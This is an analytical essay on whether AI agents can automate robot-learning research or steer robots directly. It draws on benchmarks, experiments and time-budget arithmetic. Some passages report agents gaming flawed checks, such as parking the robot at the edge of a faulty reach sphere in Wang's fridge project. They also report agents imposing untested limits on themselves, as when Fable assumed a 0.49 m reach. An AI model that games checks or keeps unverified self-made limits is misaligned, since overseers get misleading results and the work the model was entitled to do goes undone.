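The VLA nearly matched the programs where demonstrations were plentiful. RoboLab's slow simulator produced about a seventh as many teacher recordings per hour as LIBERO's. The VLA succeeded 20.8% of the time on RoboLab tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94.0% of the time on those with 300 or more. When an agent used the second half of a RoboLab session to record more demonstrations, its VLA improved roughly four times as much as when the agent retrained it on the old ones. These results fit the idea that robot learning is limited more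 by data than by training methods, at least for an agent at this level.

The VLA rarely outperformed its teacher, doing better on 15 of 305 tasks, worse on 126 and equally well on the rest. It succeeded at least once on two of the 11 tasks its teacher never solved. An automated researcher that can only teach skills it can already program would save a lot of labour, but it wouldn't give robots abilities that nobody knows how to program.

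Training did make the robot more adaptable in one respect. When Wang and colleagues moved the camera, the programs' success rate fell to 9%, because the programs calculate positions from where the camera is supposed to be. The VLA still succeeded 69% of the time. The VLA also followed instructions for unfamiliar household tasks at least as well as the programs did.

The agents showed both skill and strange gaps as researchers. One noticed that its training labels were wrong, which the training loss didn't reveal. Replaying the labels moved the arm 4.37 radians, while the teacher had moved it 14.80. But agents looked at images of their own VLA at work in only 10 of the 40 sessions the team inspected. The evidence on auto-research comes from only one model, in simulation, with mostly one run per group of tasks.

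Some of the simulated scores overstate the agents' abilities. Opus read the exact shapes of objects from the simulator's files in most of its RoboLab runs. The rules allowed this, but a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have the exact shapes of the objects it handles.

### From practice to new scenes

In the physical experiments, each agent started with an empty library and a pair of robot arms. It had up to 12 hours per task to write the control program and learn to reset the scene itself. Practice on most tasks ended early if the robot succeeded ten times in a row. An operator then set up ten new scenes for each finished program, or five for an agent controlling the robot live. Partial success earned half credit, and block stacking was scored by tower height, with ten blocks as 100%.

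| Task | Fable 5.1, program | GPT-6 Astra, program | Opus 5, program | Fable 5.1, live | GPT-6 Astra, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a bowl | 70% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Push-T | 100% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Stand a cup upright | 70% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Stack blocks | 71% | 17% | 18% | 52% | 60% |
| Spell "SEAR" with letters | 40% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Average | 70.2% | 41.4% | 35.6% | 66.4% | 88.0% |

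Success in practice predicted these scores poorly. Six of the programs reached ten successes in a row in practice, but only one of them then succeeded in all ten new scenes, and two succeeded in only four. The agents reset their own practice scenes, and without meaning to, they rarely produced difficult starting positions. In Push-T, only 10 of Opus's 64 practice attempts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, while 6 of the operator's 10 scenes did. The same concern applies to ENPIRE, whose agents also reset their own scenes and aimed for a run of successes.

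Many failures came from rules the agents had made up. Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failed or partly successful attempts and found that in 87 of them the program had stopped at a limit or followed a movement that the agent had chosen, often after one bad result. For example, Fable decided its arm could reach only 0.49 metres and never tested that limit again, although the arm could reach 0.56 metres with the gripper tilted by 15 degrees.

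GPT-6 Astra did more than twice as well when it controlled the robot live as when it wrote a program, mainly because it kept looking at new images and could correct its mistakes. Fable's results hardly changed, since it wrote scripts for nearly all its commands even during live control. Live control is slow, at a median of 12.8 minutes per attempt compared with 3.8 for a program, but it raises the possibility that some robots won't need a trained policy. The scores are rough, because each rests on one practice run and a robot that works only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five scenes about once in 20 tests.

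### Why 123 rounds of improvement didn't add up

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a longer task, tested at the National University of Singapore. A simulated robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, moving other food out of the way if necessary, which takes about 15 steps. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and later GPT-6 Astra, wrote the programs, studied the failures, and found and installed image-recognition models. Wang allowed people to repair the testing system but not to write any robot code. The robot never completed the task in several weeks and 123 rounds of improvement.

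The agents could discover skills the robot lacked. Nobody had told them that the condiments started out of the robot's view. Once the testing system reported that the robot couldn't see its target, the agents asked for a model that chooses where to look, fixed a bug in it, and gave the robot a working search routine.

But they never taught it to recognise the top shelf. The image model could find shelves but not identify the top one, so the agents wrote more and more geometric rules, until one routine had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines. A small vision-language model found the right shelf in all four camera views that Wang tried. The agents added such models only after a person suggested it, and the robot's programs never used them. GPT-6 Astra received images of the failures, so it could presumably have identified the top shelf too, but it could influence the robot only through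 code.

Long tasks also hide progress. If a robot completes step $j$ more often by an amount $\Delta p_j$, the success of the whole task rises by

$$\Delta S = \pi_j\,\Delta p_j \prod_{i>j} p_i$$

where $\pi_j$ is the chance of reaching step $j$, and each $p_i$ is the chance of completing a later step once the robot gets there. Suppose the robot reaches the grasp in 10% of attempts and, after a good grasp, finishes the task in 20%. Doubling the grasp's success from 40% to 80% then raises the success of the task by only 0.8 percentage points, which an agent would need thousands of attempts to detect. In the fridge task, more than half of the attempts failed at the first step, so the agents kept working on that step and learned little about the rest.

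People had to repair the testing system 113 times, about twice for every improvement that the agents got through its tests. For example, for much of the project the system counted any point on a sphere around the arm as within reach, and the agents learned to park the robot at the edge of that sphere, where it couldn't grasp anything. Some repairs fixed problems that the agents had reported, so the project might have needed fewer people if the agents could have fixed their tests themselves. Wang calls the project one long experiment, not a controlled study, and its recommendations are untested. The initial choice of image models could also have contributed to the weak results.

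Wang's explanation of why software is easier is convincing. A failed software test usually shows what went wrong, the agent can change the faulty code, and tests are easy to repeat and give consistent results. So agents got further, and sooner, in ordinary machine learning than in robot learning. Khandelwal and Gupta cite *The AI Scientist*, a system that ran machine-learning experiments from start to finish and wrote them up, and a successor that produced papers good enough for academic workshops. In Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch, an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and tests the result. These projects are small and need only a computer. They show that agents can run the research loop, but not that they can make important discoveries with it.

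### An exam for robot-learning engineers

*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 combinations of language model and coding tool on 51 simulated tasks. The tasks cover controlling a robot, training policies, estimating positions from camera images, and designing mechanical parts, and each area counts for a quarter of the total score out of 100. GPT-6 Astra came first with 73.4, Fable 5.1 scored 64.0, and Opus 5 scored 53.4. The ranking includes no human engineers, so it doesn't show how close the agents are to replacing one.

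Newer models did much better overall. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scored 24.3, less than half of what Opus 5 scored two months later. But scores have risen much less for training VLAs than for controlling simulated robots. In the VLA tasks, an agent has four hours and one GPU to design and train a small VLA from demonstrations. Opus 4.8 scored 57.1, compared with 63.0 for Opus 5, 63.9 for Astra and 65.4 for Fable 5.1. Four hours may give better models little room to show their abilities, or the available data may limit all of them.

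The agents improved mainly on what they could measure. In 29 of 36 sessions, the final VLA beat the first version the agent tested. But when the exam included disturbances the agents hadn't seen, scores were 19 points lower than in development on one set of tasks and 41 points lower on another. Some agents had prepared by inventing their own disturbances, but this didn't close the gap.

The agents did worst at predicting physical consequences. Each agent had to design a wheeled base that could carry any of three robot arms. Nearly all the designs passed the basic structural checks, but all 11 scored zero for the margin against tipping over in the worst case. *AI 2027* assumes that AI can get new robots right after very few prototypes, but these agents couldn't do that even for a simple base. However, they had only two hours and couldn't see exactly how the test would work.

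### What agents do and what people still do

The projects differ too much to summarize with a single figure such as "60% automated", but AI agents and humans divided the work in fairly similar ways across them.

| Part of the job | What agents have done | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Invented practice tasks in simulation | Chose the target tasks and the robots |
| Building the set-up | Wrote resets and success checks for four real tasks | Supplied the robots, recorded examples, and assessed the checks |
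| Running experiments | Trained, tested and compared policies for hours | Kept the robot fleet running |
| Finding out what went wrong | Traced simulator crashes and wrong training labels | Repaired faulty tests, 113 times in Wang's project |
| Improving the method | Combined and tuned known techniques | Created most of the models and algorithms that the agents used |
| Judging the result | Ran automatic checks, some of them badly wrong | Set up new scenes and confirmed the verdicts |

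Agents have taken over much of the daily work on short, table-top tasks with a clear measure of success. That covers a good deal of what a junior researcher does, and in ENPIRE they did it on real robots. Their results were much weaker on longer tasks or in scenes they hadn't prepared themselves. Many of these failures look like bad judgement about experiments, such as trusting a faulty check, practising only on easy cases or never retesting a rule. Better models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and Aschenbrenner's superhuman researchers might make almost none.

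There is less evidence that agents can come up with new ideas. Aschenbrenner's argument requires automated researchers to find a training method that greatly reduces the data a robot needs, and none of these agents found one. They had only hours or weeks, and their task was mostly to produce a working policy, so this doesn't show that they can't find such a method. In auto-research, an agent did try to train a general-purpose model, and its best remedy was to collect more demonstrations.

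## Could a capable AI drive robots directly, without a trained robot policy?

If an AI can steer a robot it has never used before, nobody has to train a policy for that robot, and the shortage of demonstrations matters much less. A reader made this argument in a comment on Inference Magazine's article on robots and takeoff, which assumed that AIs would do research on robot algorithms. The reader asked why the AIs wouldn't simply pilot the robots. The comment said that people can operate almost any teleoperated robot fairly well "after hours not years of practice", and that an intelligence explosion whose AIs were worse at this than people would not deserve the name.

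Steven Byrnes (2024), who works on AI safety, makes a similar claim in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short FAQ for a broad audience. He says future algorithms will be able to do things like "piloting teleoperated robots with great skill after very little practice", because human brains can do this and don't work by magic. He doesn't say how soon this will happen, and he says ChatGPT is not this kind of AI.

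If they are right, capable robots would need neither better learning algorithms nor large robot datasets, and the time needed on physical robots would shrink to a few hours of practice for each type. But an AI pilot can't do more than the robot's body allows, and human operators using today's robots take several times as long as people using their hands. Another comment under the same article objects that existing robots are too few and too limited to replace people at most tasks, however brilliantly somebody programs them.

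### Which AI would have the skill?

Byrnes's claim is close to true by definition if AGI means an AI that can do everything a human brain can do. Even if AGI only means an AI that can do every remote job, it would have to be able to steer machines such as drones, because some remote jobs consist of doing that.

The forecast of fast progress in robotics instead starts from an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. That AI would have to write code, design experiments and interpret results, but it could be excellent at all of these and still misjudge the distance between a gripper and a pin. *AI 2027* has a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and an AI that beats the best people at every cognitive task in December. Skilled AI pilots would therefore follow the researcher by about four months if piloting a robot counts as a cognitive task; otherwise, the scenario gives no date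 for them.

The comparison with human operators is also less favourable than it looks, because operators start with a lifetime of physical experience. They already know how to judge depth, how hard to press, and what a jammed pin looks like. In a few hours, they learn only how a particular robot responds, such as how far the gripper moves for a given hand movement and how late it reacts. The example therefore shows that adaptation can be quick after long general training, as it was when DreamZero adapted to a new robot from 30 minutes of recordings.

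A large language model has had long general training too, but on text, images and sometimes video. People can put little of their movement skill into words, and video doesn't record forces. But many human operators work from camera images without any sense of touch, so an AI pilot would have the same information. Experiments are needed to find out whether its training has prepared it to use that information.

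### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested both people and AI on an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025 the company gave eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, a day to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. They first used the manufacturer's handheld controller, and after some practice they could nudge the ball back to a patch of fake grass. This fits the claim that people learn such things in hours, but they were only choosing where the robot should walk, while its built-in software moved the legs.

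The participants then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and laser scanner, write a program for steering it, and program it to fetch the ball by itself. One team of four could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other team of four worked without it. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where wrong claims online had misled the other team, which needed a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. With only two teams, the difference could be due in large part to who was on them.

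Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tried again at Anthropic with Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361.

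Opus still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the grass, but with poor control. Ilie and colleagues contrast this with people steering by hand, who quickly notice when the ball drifts, work out how their last command caused the error, and adjust the next one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the participants who tried to write a program for this step also failed. An employee with more robotics experience wrote one that worked, and the researchers think it very likely that current Claude models could too, with more time and help.

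Opus could work out how to use an unfamiliar machine in minutes, which is part of what an AI would need to drive robots directly. Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and attributes the gains to general scaling. That supports the idea that robot skills improve with general ability. The experiment provides little evidence about delicate movements, since none of the tasks required control of individual motors.

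### Language models at the controls

For years, most researchers thought language models might plan a robot's work but could not control its movements. According to *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), they thought the models answered too slowly, had poor spatial intelligence, and did not understand causes and physics well enough. Isola, at MIT, thinks these limits are starting to disappear with models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

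The clearest sign of this is *VIA* (2026), in which ordinary coding agents controlled robots through a visual interface, with no robot training. The tests covered six simulated table-top tasks and five real ones that also required the robot to move around. With OpenAI's Codex, the success rate rose from 38% using the Terra 5.6 model to 73% using Sol 5.6 and 100% using Astra. Anthropic's Claude Code showed a similar trend. The interface stayed the same, so the improvement came from the models.

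The agents could also use demonstrations written as plain text. A list of example waypoints (positions for the gripper to pass through) raised success on the simulated tasks from 62% to 76% with Claude Code and from 68% to 74% with Codex. This is a small step towards learning from practice, though someone else had to supply the examples. Most tasks cost a few dollars per success. At $30 an hour, three dollars pays for six minutes of a person's time, which is more than enough to put one object on a shelf.

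Models that succeed at every task on a short list may still control robots less well than people do. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) examined Astra's individual actions across 12 sets of manipulation tests. Astra reliably matched instructions to the right objects but was weak at grasping and alignment. It often recovered when a movement went wrong, though it did so much better after some kinds of failure than others. Astra also judged the actions, but the team checked its judgments against those of human annotators. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes an earlier study in simulation that found a similar gap between understanding a task and controlling movement precisely.

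For the pin, this would mean that the AI finds the right pin and hole but has trouble lining them up. Isola also says that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems. He expects the bigger effect to be on how fast robot intelligence spreads, because any robot with an internet connection could get a capable controller through a software update, without new chips or sensors. The same connection could also let hackers in.

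### Seconds against milliseconds

Figure's Helix sends movement commands 200 times a second. Albertson (2026), in *astra model*, a post on a hobby robotics mailing list, says that guiding a grasp by video requires 30 images a second and that a model in the cloud can't keep up. This is one hobbyist's rough figure and is probably too strict, since DreamZero controls robots with about seven predictions a second, each covering 1.6 seconds of movement.

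If a large model takes five seconds to answer, a robot that needs 200 commands a second would need 1,000 commands from a single answer. The table shows how far a pin would fall before the next decision could take effect if the pin slipped from the gripper just after the camera took a picture.

| Who or what decides | Time to a new decision | Distance the pin falls |
|---|---|---|
| Helix's fast policy | 0.005 s | 0.1 mm |
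| Video at 30 images a second | 0.033 s | 5 mm |
| DreamZero | 0.15 s | 11 cm |
| A person reacting to what they see | about 0.25 s | about 30 cm |
| A large model that needs five seconds | 5 s | it has long been on the floor |

To match a human operator, a model would therefore need to respond about four times a second, which is much easier than responding 200 times. People can work with slow reactions because they predict what will happen and keep moving in the meantime.

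Many jobs tolerate much longer delays. A cup on a table stays where it is while the model computes. If a pin jams, an ordinary program can stop the arm when the force on the wrist exceeds a limit, which gives the model time to respond. But when a robot is pouring water at 50 millilitres a second, stopping five seconds late adds a quarter of a litre. Tolerance for delay is probably why live control already works on table-top tasks such as stacking blocks. On the SEAR benchmark, live control raised Astra's average score from 41% to 88%, though the median attempt took 12.8 minutes.

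Simulated tests can hide this problem. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), GPT-6, Claude Opus and Gemini controlled a robot arm in the LIBERO simulator. At each turn, the model received camera images, the robot's state and the history, and chose a position for the gripper. An ordinary program broke the movement into many small commands, and the model got new images only after the last command had run. If the arm moves 30 cm at 10 cm a second and takes 20 commands a second, one decision becomes 60 commands, and the model can't correct anything for three seconds. But LIBERO's simulated objects move only when a command runs, so the pin wouldn't fall any further while the model worked out its answer, however long that took.

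Developers can save some time by letting the robot move while the model computes its next decision. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), which calls model speed a major bottleneck, presents software that does this. If a task requires 20 decisions, each with ten seconds of computing and four of movement, it takes 280 seconds without overlap and about 204 with it. But the model has to choose the next movement before it has seen how the current one ends, which is risky when the pin is about to touch the rim.

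Faster models would help more. Ye and colleagues made DreamZero 38 times faster, and the same speedup would cut a five-second answer to 0.13 seconds. Large language models may be harder to speed up, and connecting to a distant data centre adds delay. But in *AI 2027*, the most advanced AIs of late 2027 think roughly 50 times as fast as people, so reaction time would hardly limit them.

### A slow planner with a fast policy

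The usual answer to the timing problem today is a two-speed design like Helix's, in which a slow model chooses what to do and a fast policy on the robot carries out the movements. Albertson suggests a similar design, with Astra as the upper layer and an RL-trained policy as the lower one. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) compares an agent that controls the robot directly with one that can call on a trained policy. In the second setup, the agent plans, monitors progress and recovers from errors, while the policy supplies movements learned from robot demonstrations.

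The handover between the agent and the policy can fail in new ways, which the EBench study also sets out to examine. For example, the policy might stop with the pin halfway into the hole, and the agent might judge from an overhead camera image that the job is done.

A two-speed robot still needs robot learning, so it only partly supports the argument for direct piloting, but its policy might have much less to learn. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Astra was weak at grasping and alignment, which are short movements that many jobs share, and the *InsertAnything* policy learned to insert parts entirely in simulation. If a general model could handle everything else, developers might need a modest set of reliable contact skills instead of demonstrations for every job in every kind of workplace. That would make the many-tasks level considerably easier to reach. Folding a shirt or threading a cable would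 benefit less, because the object changes shape throughout the job, leaving no short, difficult step to hand over to a policy.

### What would show the argument right

A fair test would give an AI a robot it had never encountered, the manual, and a few hours of practice, then compare it with a person who had practised on the same robot for just as long. Both would work from the same camera images under the same time limit, in scenes that someone else had set up. The tasks should include tight fits and moving objects, and the AI should control the robot without a trained policy. If the AI did as well as the person on several different robots, the claim about "hours not years" would hold for AI too.

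Parts of this test already exist. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave language models control over toy systems, simulated robots, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot, at several levels from direct motor commands upwards. Running the same model at each level shows how much of its success depends on the software between it and the motors. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* describes RoboICL, which comes closest to practical use. RoboICL gives Astra demonstrations and a memory of its earlier interactions without changing its network, and Astra uses them to produce numerical commands for simulated tasks and a real arm.

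Most of the other tests measure how well a model does on its first try at a task, while the argument is about how quickly it improves. A model that started at 40% and reached 95% after three hours of practice would be better evidence than one that scored 80% at once and stayed there. How the model got its skill would also matter. If AI companies began training their general models on large amounts of robot data, live control would probably improve, but that would be robot learning done as part of language-model training, and it would need the same recordings of movement and contact.

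## How much faster would superhuman researchers make robot learning?

Whether an AI trains a policy or controls the robot directly, someone has to test how well it works on a physical robot. The longer these tests take, the less a research programme gains from faster thinking. Nobody has directly measured how much testing limits the speedup, but simple arithmetic shows what anyone forecasting fast progress has to assume.

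### Robot-hours as a research input

Economists describe research with a production function, a rule for how much progress a given mix of inputs yields. In Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, progress in AI algorithms has two inputs, research effort and computing power for experiments, and more of one does little good without more of the other. A million researchers who shared a few chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Aschenbrenner calls limited computing power probably the most important bottleneck, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts it among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone.

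Robot learning has a third input, robot-hours. The pin policy needs them for demonstrations, practice and tests, in addition to chips for training. In the ENPIRE project, Xiao and colleagues had coding agents run experiments on eight robot stations. They write that for such research "the binding resource is the agent's robot-access budget, not its compute".

But they also measured robot utilisation, the share of research time in which the robot is running an experiment. A perfectly efficient agent would approach 100%, and none of the agents reached it. Robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code, fixed bugs or waited for the language model to answer, so in 2026 slow thinking still wasted robot time. Agents that thought 100 times as fast would use up this idle time before they ran short of robots.

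Robots are also easier to buy than advanced chips, at least in the numbers that research needs. The HumanScale team puts the price of a low-cost two-armed station at about $20,000, so 1,000 stations would cost about $20 million. If each ran 20 hours a day, the fleet would produce 20,000 robot-hours in a single day, as much as the most generous count of all public robot data. It would also need floor space, spare parts and staff. Five people operated ENPIRE's eight stations, though probably not full time, and a fleet of 1,000 would have to run with far fewer people per station.

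### Do the answers about chips apply to robots?

Inference Magazine argues that we can't assume robot algorithms would improve as fast as AI research, because testing them takes expensive physical feedback. Failures are also more dangerous, since a self-driving car's mistake might do harm, while a language model's wrong answer to a maths problem does not.

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of the same chips, and some of these reasons apply to robots more than others.

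Superhuman researchers could run small experiments. Researchers usually test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one. The first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on eight GPUs for a few days. Aschenbrenner expects that an AI company's training cluster will eventually be able to run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year. Physical experiments can't be scaled down in the same way. A smaller policy trains faster, but the robot arm still needs about 20 seconds to insert a pin, so researchers can save time on the robot only by making fewer attempts.

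Running fewer attempts also makes measurements less precise. Developers score a language model by its average prediction error over millions of words, which reveals small improvements. An attempt with the pin takes 30 seconds and yields only a "yes" or "no". Researchers can also measure a robot policy's prediction error, but they disagree about how well it indicates performance on the robot. The nearest equivalent to a small experiment is a simulated one, so this reply depends on how accurate the simulator is.

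Another reason is that automated researchers would make fewer mistakes. Aschenbrenner's colleagues at AI companies agreed that most projects could use three to ten times less computing power by avoiding silly bugs, getting things right the first time and running only the most informative experiments. This advantage carries over better to robot learning. An automated researcher could check every line of the pin policy's training code and run it in a simulator before the arm moved. But some faults appear only on the physical robot. In ENPIRE, one useful late improvement compensated for errors in the arm's own controller, which reading the training code would not have revealed.

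Aschenbrenner also expects AI to have better intuitions. He describes an intern at a leading AI company who kept proposing experiments, and a senior researcher who kept replying that the results were already predictable. He suggests that an AI could train on the outcomes of millions of machine-learning experiments and learn to predict the result of a large training run from its first 1%.

Robot learning has no comparable record. According to *Physical AI*, published work in the field gives too little information about how many trials researchers ran, where the objects started, what counted as success and how the policies failed. An AI that had read all of it would probably have weaker intuitions about robots than about language models. A company with 1,000 stations could build a much better record within months, but doing so would take robot-hours.

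Efficiency gains also build on each other. If automated researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, they can run ten times as many experiments. A method that needed a tenth of the demonstrations would also free up robot time. Generalist's newer models already need far less robot time per task, partly because of more pretraining data. Testing doesn't benefit, because a better learning method doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to measure a success rate.

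Aschenbrenner imagines future robots moving at ten times human speed or more, which would shorten every attempt at a task. Today's robots are often several times slower than people, so they have room to speed up. But a faster robot would still have to wait for a dropped pin to fall or a towel to settle.

Aschenbrenner takes one version of the objection particularly seriously. His friend James Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academic machine-learning researchers contribute so little to the leading AI models if research effort matters so much, and concluded that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other problems and didn't know what the companies knew. A similar question about robots is why walking has progressed faster than handling objects. Researchers could improve walking policies without much robot time, which fits the idea that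 robot-hours limit progress. But walking is also easier to simulate, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

Inference Magazine concedes that automated researchers could reduce the problem by designing better simulated environments. ENPIRE also shows how to limit the damage from failures on a workbench. Its software limits how hard the grippers can squeeze, so a misaligned pin makes the arm stall instead of breaking something, and the stations can run unattended. The objection is therefore weaker for inserting pins than for driving cars or lifting patients out of bed.

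### A simple model of the total time

A research programme can be divided into time for thinking (including writing code), time on robots, and time that nothing can shorten. With automated researchers, the total becomes

$$T = \frac{H}{s} + \frac{R}{n\,e} + F$$

where $H$ is the thinking time that human researchers would need and $s$ is how much faster the AI thinks. $R$ is the time the programme would spend on robots with today's fleet and methods, $n$ is how many times larger the fleet becomes, and $e$ is how many times more the researchers learn from each robot-hour. $F$ is the fixed time. Part of it goes on waiting for new parts to arrive, and part on finding out whether a finger pad survives a month of use, which takes about a month.

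Suppose people would need ten years to reach some goal in robot learning, of which six are thinking, three are robot time and one is fixed. These numbers are assumptions for illustration, not estimates. With thinking 100 times faster, ten times as many robots and three times as much learned per robot-hour,

$$T = \frac{6}{100} + \frac{3}{10 \times 3} + 1 = 1.16\ \text{years}$$

The table keeps the 100-fold speed-up in thinking and varies the rest.

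| Robots | Learned per robot-hour | Thinking | Robot time | Fixed time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | Same | 0.06 years | 3 years | 1 year | 4.1 years |
| Twice as many | Same | 0.06 years | 1.5 years | 1 year | 2.6 years |
| Ten times as many | Three times as much | 0.06 years | 0.1 years | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| Unlimited | Any | 0.06 years | 0 years | 1 year | 1.1 years |

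Thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times would save another 20 days. Beyond a certain point, then, more intelligence helps mainly by getting more out of each robot-hour or finding a programme that needs less robot time. The gain could be much larger than threefold. If a simulator could screen out all but 20 of every 1,000 versions of a policy, as in the earlier pin example, robot time would fall to a fiftieth, and the programme would take about 1.1 years with no extra robots.

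The split between thinking and robot time matters only if robots stay scarce. With three years of thinking and six of robot time, doubling the fleet gives a total of 4.0 years, compared with 2.6 under the earlier split. With ten times the robots and threefold efficiency, the total is about 1.2 years under either split. Fixed time matters in every case. If fixed time were three years and robot time only one, the programme would still take at least three years.

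On the strong reading of the forecast, robots can do most manual work within months. For that to happen in six months under the favourable assumptions, the fixed time could be no more than about four months. The weak reading, a few years, is consistent with every row of the table from the second down.

The formula's simplifications could make the answer too low or too high. It adds the parts together as if they happened one after another, but people already think while robots run, and speeding up that thinking wouldn't save any time. But some of the time that looks fixed might shrink. For example, engineers can test a finger pad for wear by loading it much more heavily than normal, although parts don't always fail the same way under heavier loads.

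### How much eight robots helped

ENPIRE offers a rare measurement of how robot-learning research speeds up with more robots. Going from one robot and one agent to eight of each cut the time for pin insertion from over 90 minutes to about 40, and for Push-T, a block-pushing task, from roughly five hours to two. Xiao and colleagues also say that their agents reached 100% on pin insertion faster than a leading method that relies on human help and that some of the same researchers had developed earlier.

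Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program speeds up when it runs on several processors. Applied to a fleet of $n$ robots, the speed-up is

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

where $p$ is the share of the work that the robots can divide among themselves. The rest takes the same time with any number of robots, so the speed-up can never exceed $1/(1-p)$.

Eight robots learned Push-T 2.5 times as fast as one, which gives $p \approx 0.69$ and a maximum speed-up of about 3.2. If the pin task took one robot exactly 90 minutes, eight robots were 2.25 times as fast, so $p$ is about 0.63 and the maximum speed-up is about 2.7. On this reading, no fleet could solve Push-T in less than about 94 minutes or the pin task in less than about 33. Going from eight robots to sixteen would save only 13 minutes on Push-T.

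These ceilings are very uncertain. The curve always fits two measurements exactly, so we can't tell from the fit whether the law applies. The times are also rounded, and if the Push-T times are correct only to the nearest hour, that ceiling could be between about 2 and 6. One robot would have needed at least 90 minutes for the pin, and if it needed two hours, that ceiling rises to 4.2.

The ceilings could be too low for superhuman researchers because much of the undivided time may be thinking. If all 33 minutes of it on the pin task were spent reading, coding and waiting for the language model, and an AI did this 100 times as fast, eight robots would finish in about seven and a half minutes. But some of the 33 minutes may be testing. The agents' goal was 50 successes in a row, which would take one robot 25 minutes at 30 seconds per attempt. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten this, though several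 robots could share the attempts.

They could also be too high. Amdahl's law leaves out the time spent on coordination, which grows with the size of a team. In ENPIRE, robots in larger fleets were busy for a smaller share of the time, because the agents spent more time reading and summarising each other's work. The agents' token use per minute grew roughly in line with the fleet up to four agents, then jumped at eight. A fleet of 100 organised the same way might do worse than the law predicts, and would certainly be expensive to run.

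Both tasks were also small problems, on which eight agents quickly run out of useful things to try. A programme covering thousands of tasks would be easier to divide, since one group of robots could practise with pins while another folded towels. The ceilings therefore apply better to mastering a single skill than to robot learning as a whole.

### The cost of proof

However researchers find a good policy, they have to show that it is good. If a policy fails with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^n$. An engineer who sees $n$ straight successes can rule out a failure rate of $q$ with 95% confidence once that chance drops to 5%, which gives

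$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| Straight successes | Highest failure rate still plausible | Robot time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 13.9% | 10 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 25 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 2.5 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 25 hours |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% | 250 hours |

One hundred successes in a row give only about 63% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, according to *Pocket Stats, part 3*, Process Excellence Network's guide to factory testing. The documentation of reliability, a software library for engineers, also gives 2,995 as the number of trials without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Accepting more risk makes the test much shorter. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with testing policies trained by RL, showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes about 45 attempts without a failure.

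Most robot-learning results rest on far fewer attempts than the stricter rows require. ENPIRE's target of 50 successes in a row, with up to eight tries allowed for each, is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The agents in the SEAR benchmark usually stopped practising after ten. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), using a slightly different method that also gives an upper limit, calculates that ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate of 72% to 100%.

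A policy has to be much better than the required standard to be likely to pass such a test. A policy that fails once in 200 attempts has half the failure rate that the 1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a failure. One that fails once in 1,000 attempts passes about three times in four. A test that allows some failures needs more attempts.

Researchers also need to know which of two versions of a policy is better, and this becomes harder as both improve. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that when two policies differ by 18 percentage points after 20 attempts each, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the one that scored lower is better. Measuring a single success rate to within ten points takes about 100 attempts. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% takes about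 400 attempts per version, or three robot-hours. Detecting an improvement from 99% to 99.5% takes about 4,700, or 39 robot-hours.

A large fleet could do this for a single task. The 1,000 stations would produce 7.3 million robot-hours a year, enough for about 94,000 comparisons between versions at the 99% level. That is close to the 100,000 GPT-4-sized experiments a year that Aschenbrenner assumes for AI research. Across 1,000 tasks, the same fleet could make about 94 comparisons per task, and across 10,000 tasks only nine. Researchers at the manual-work level would therefore need robot skills that transfer between tasks, so that they didn't have to test every change on every task.

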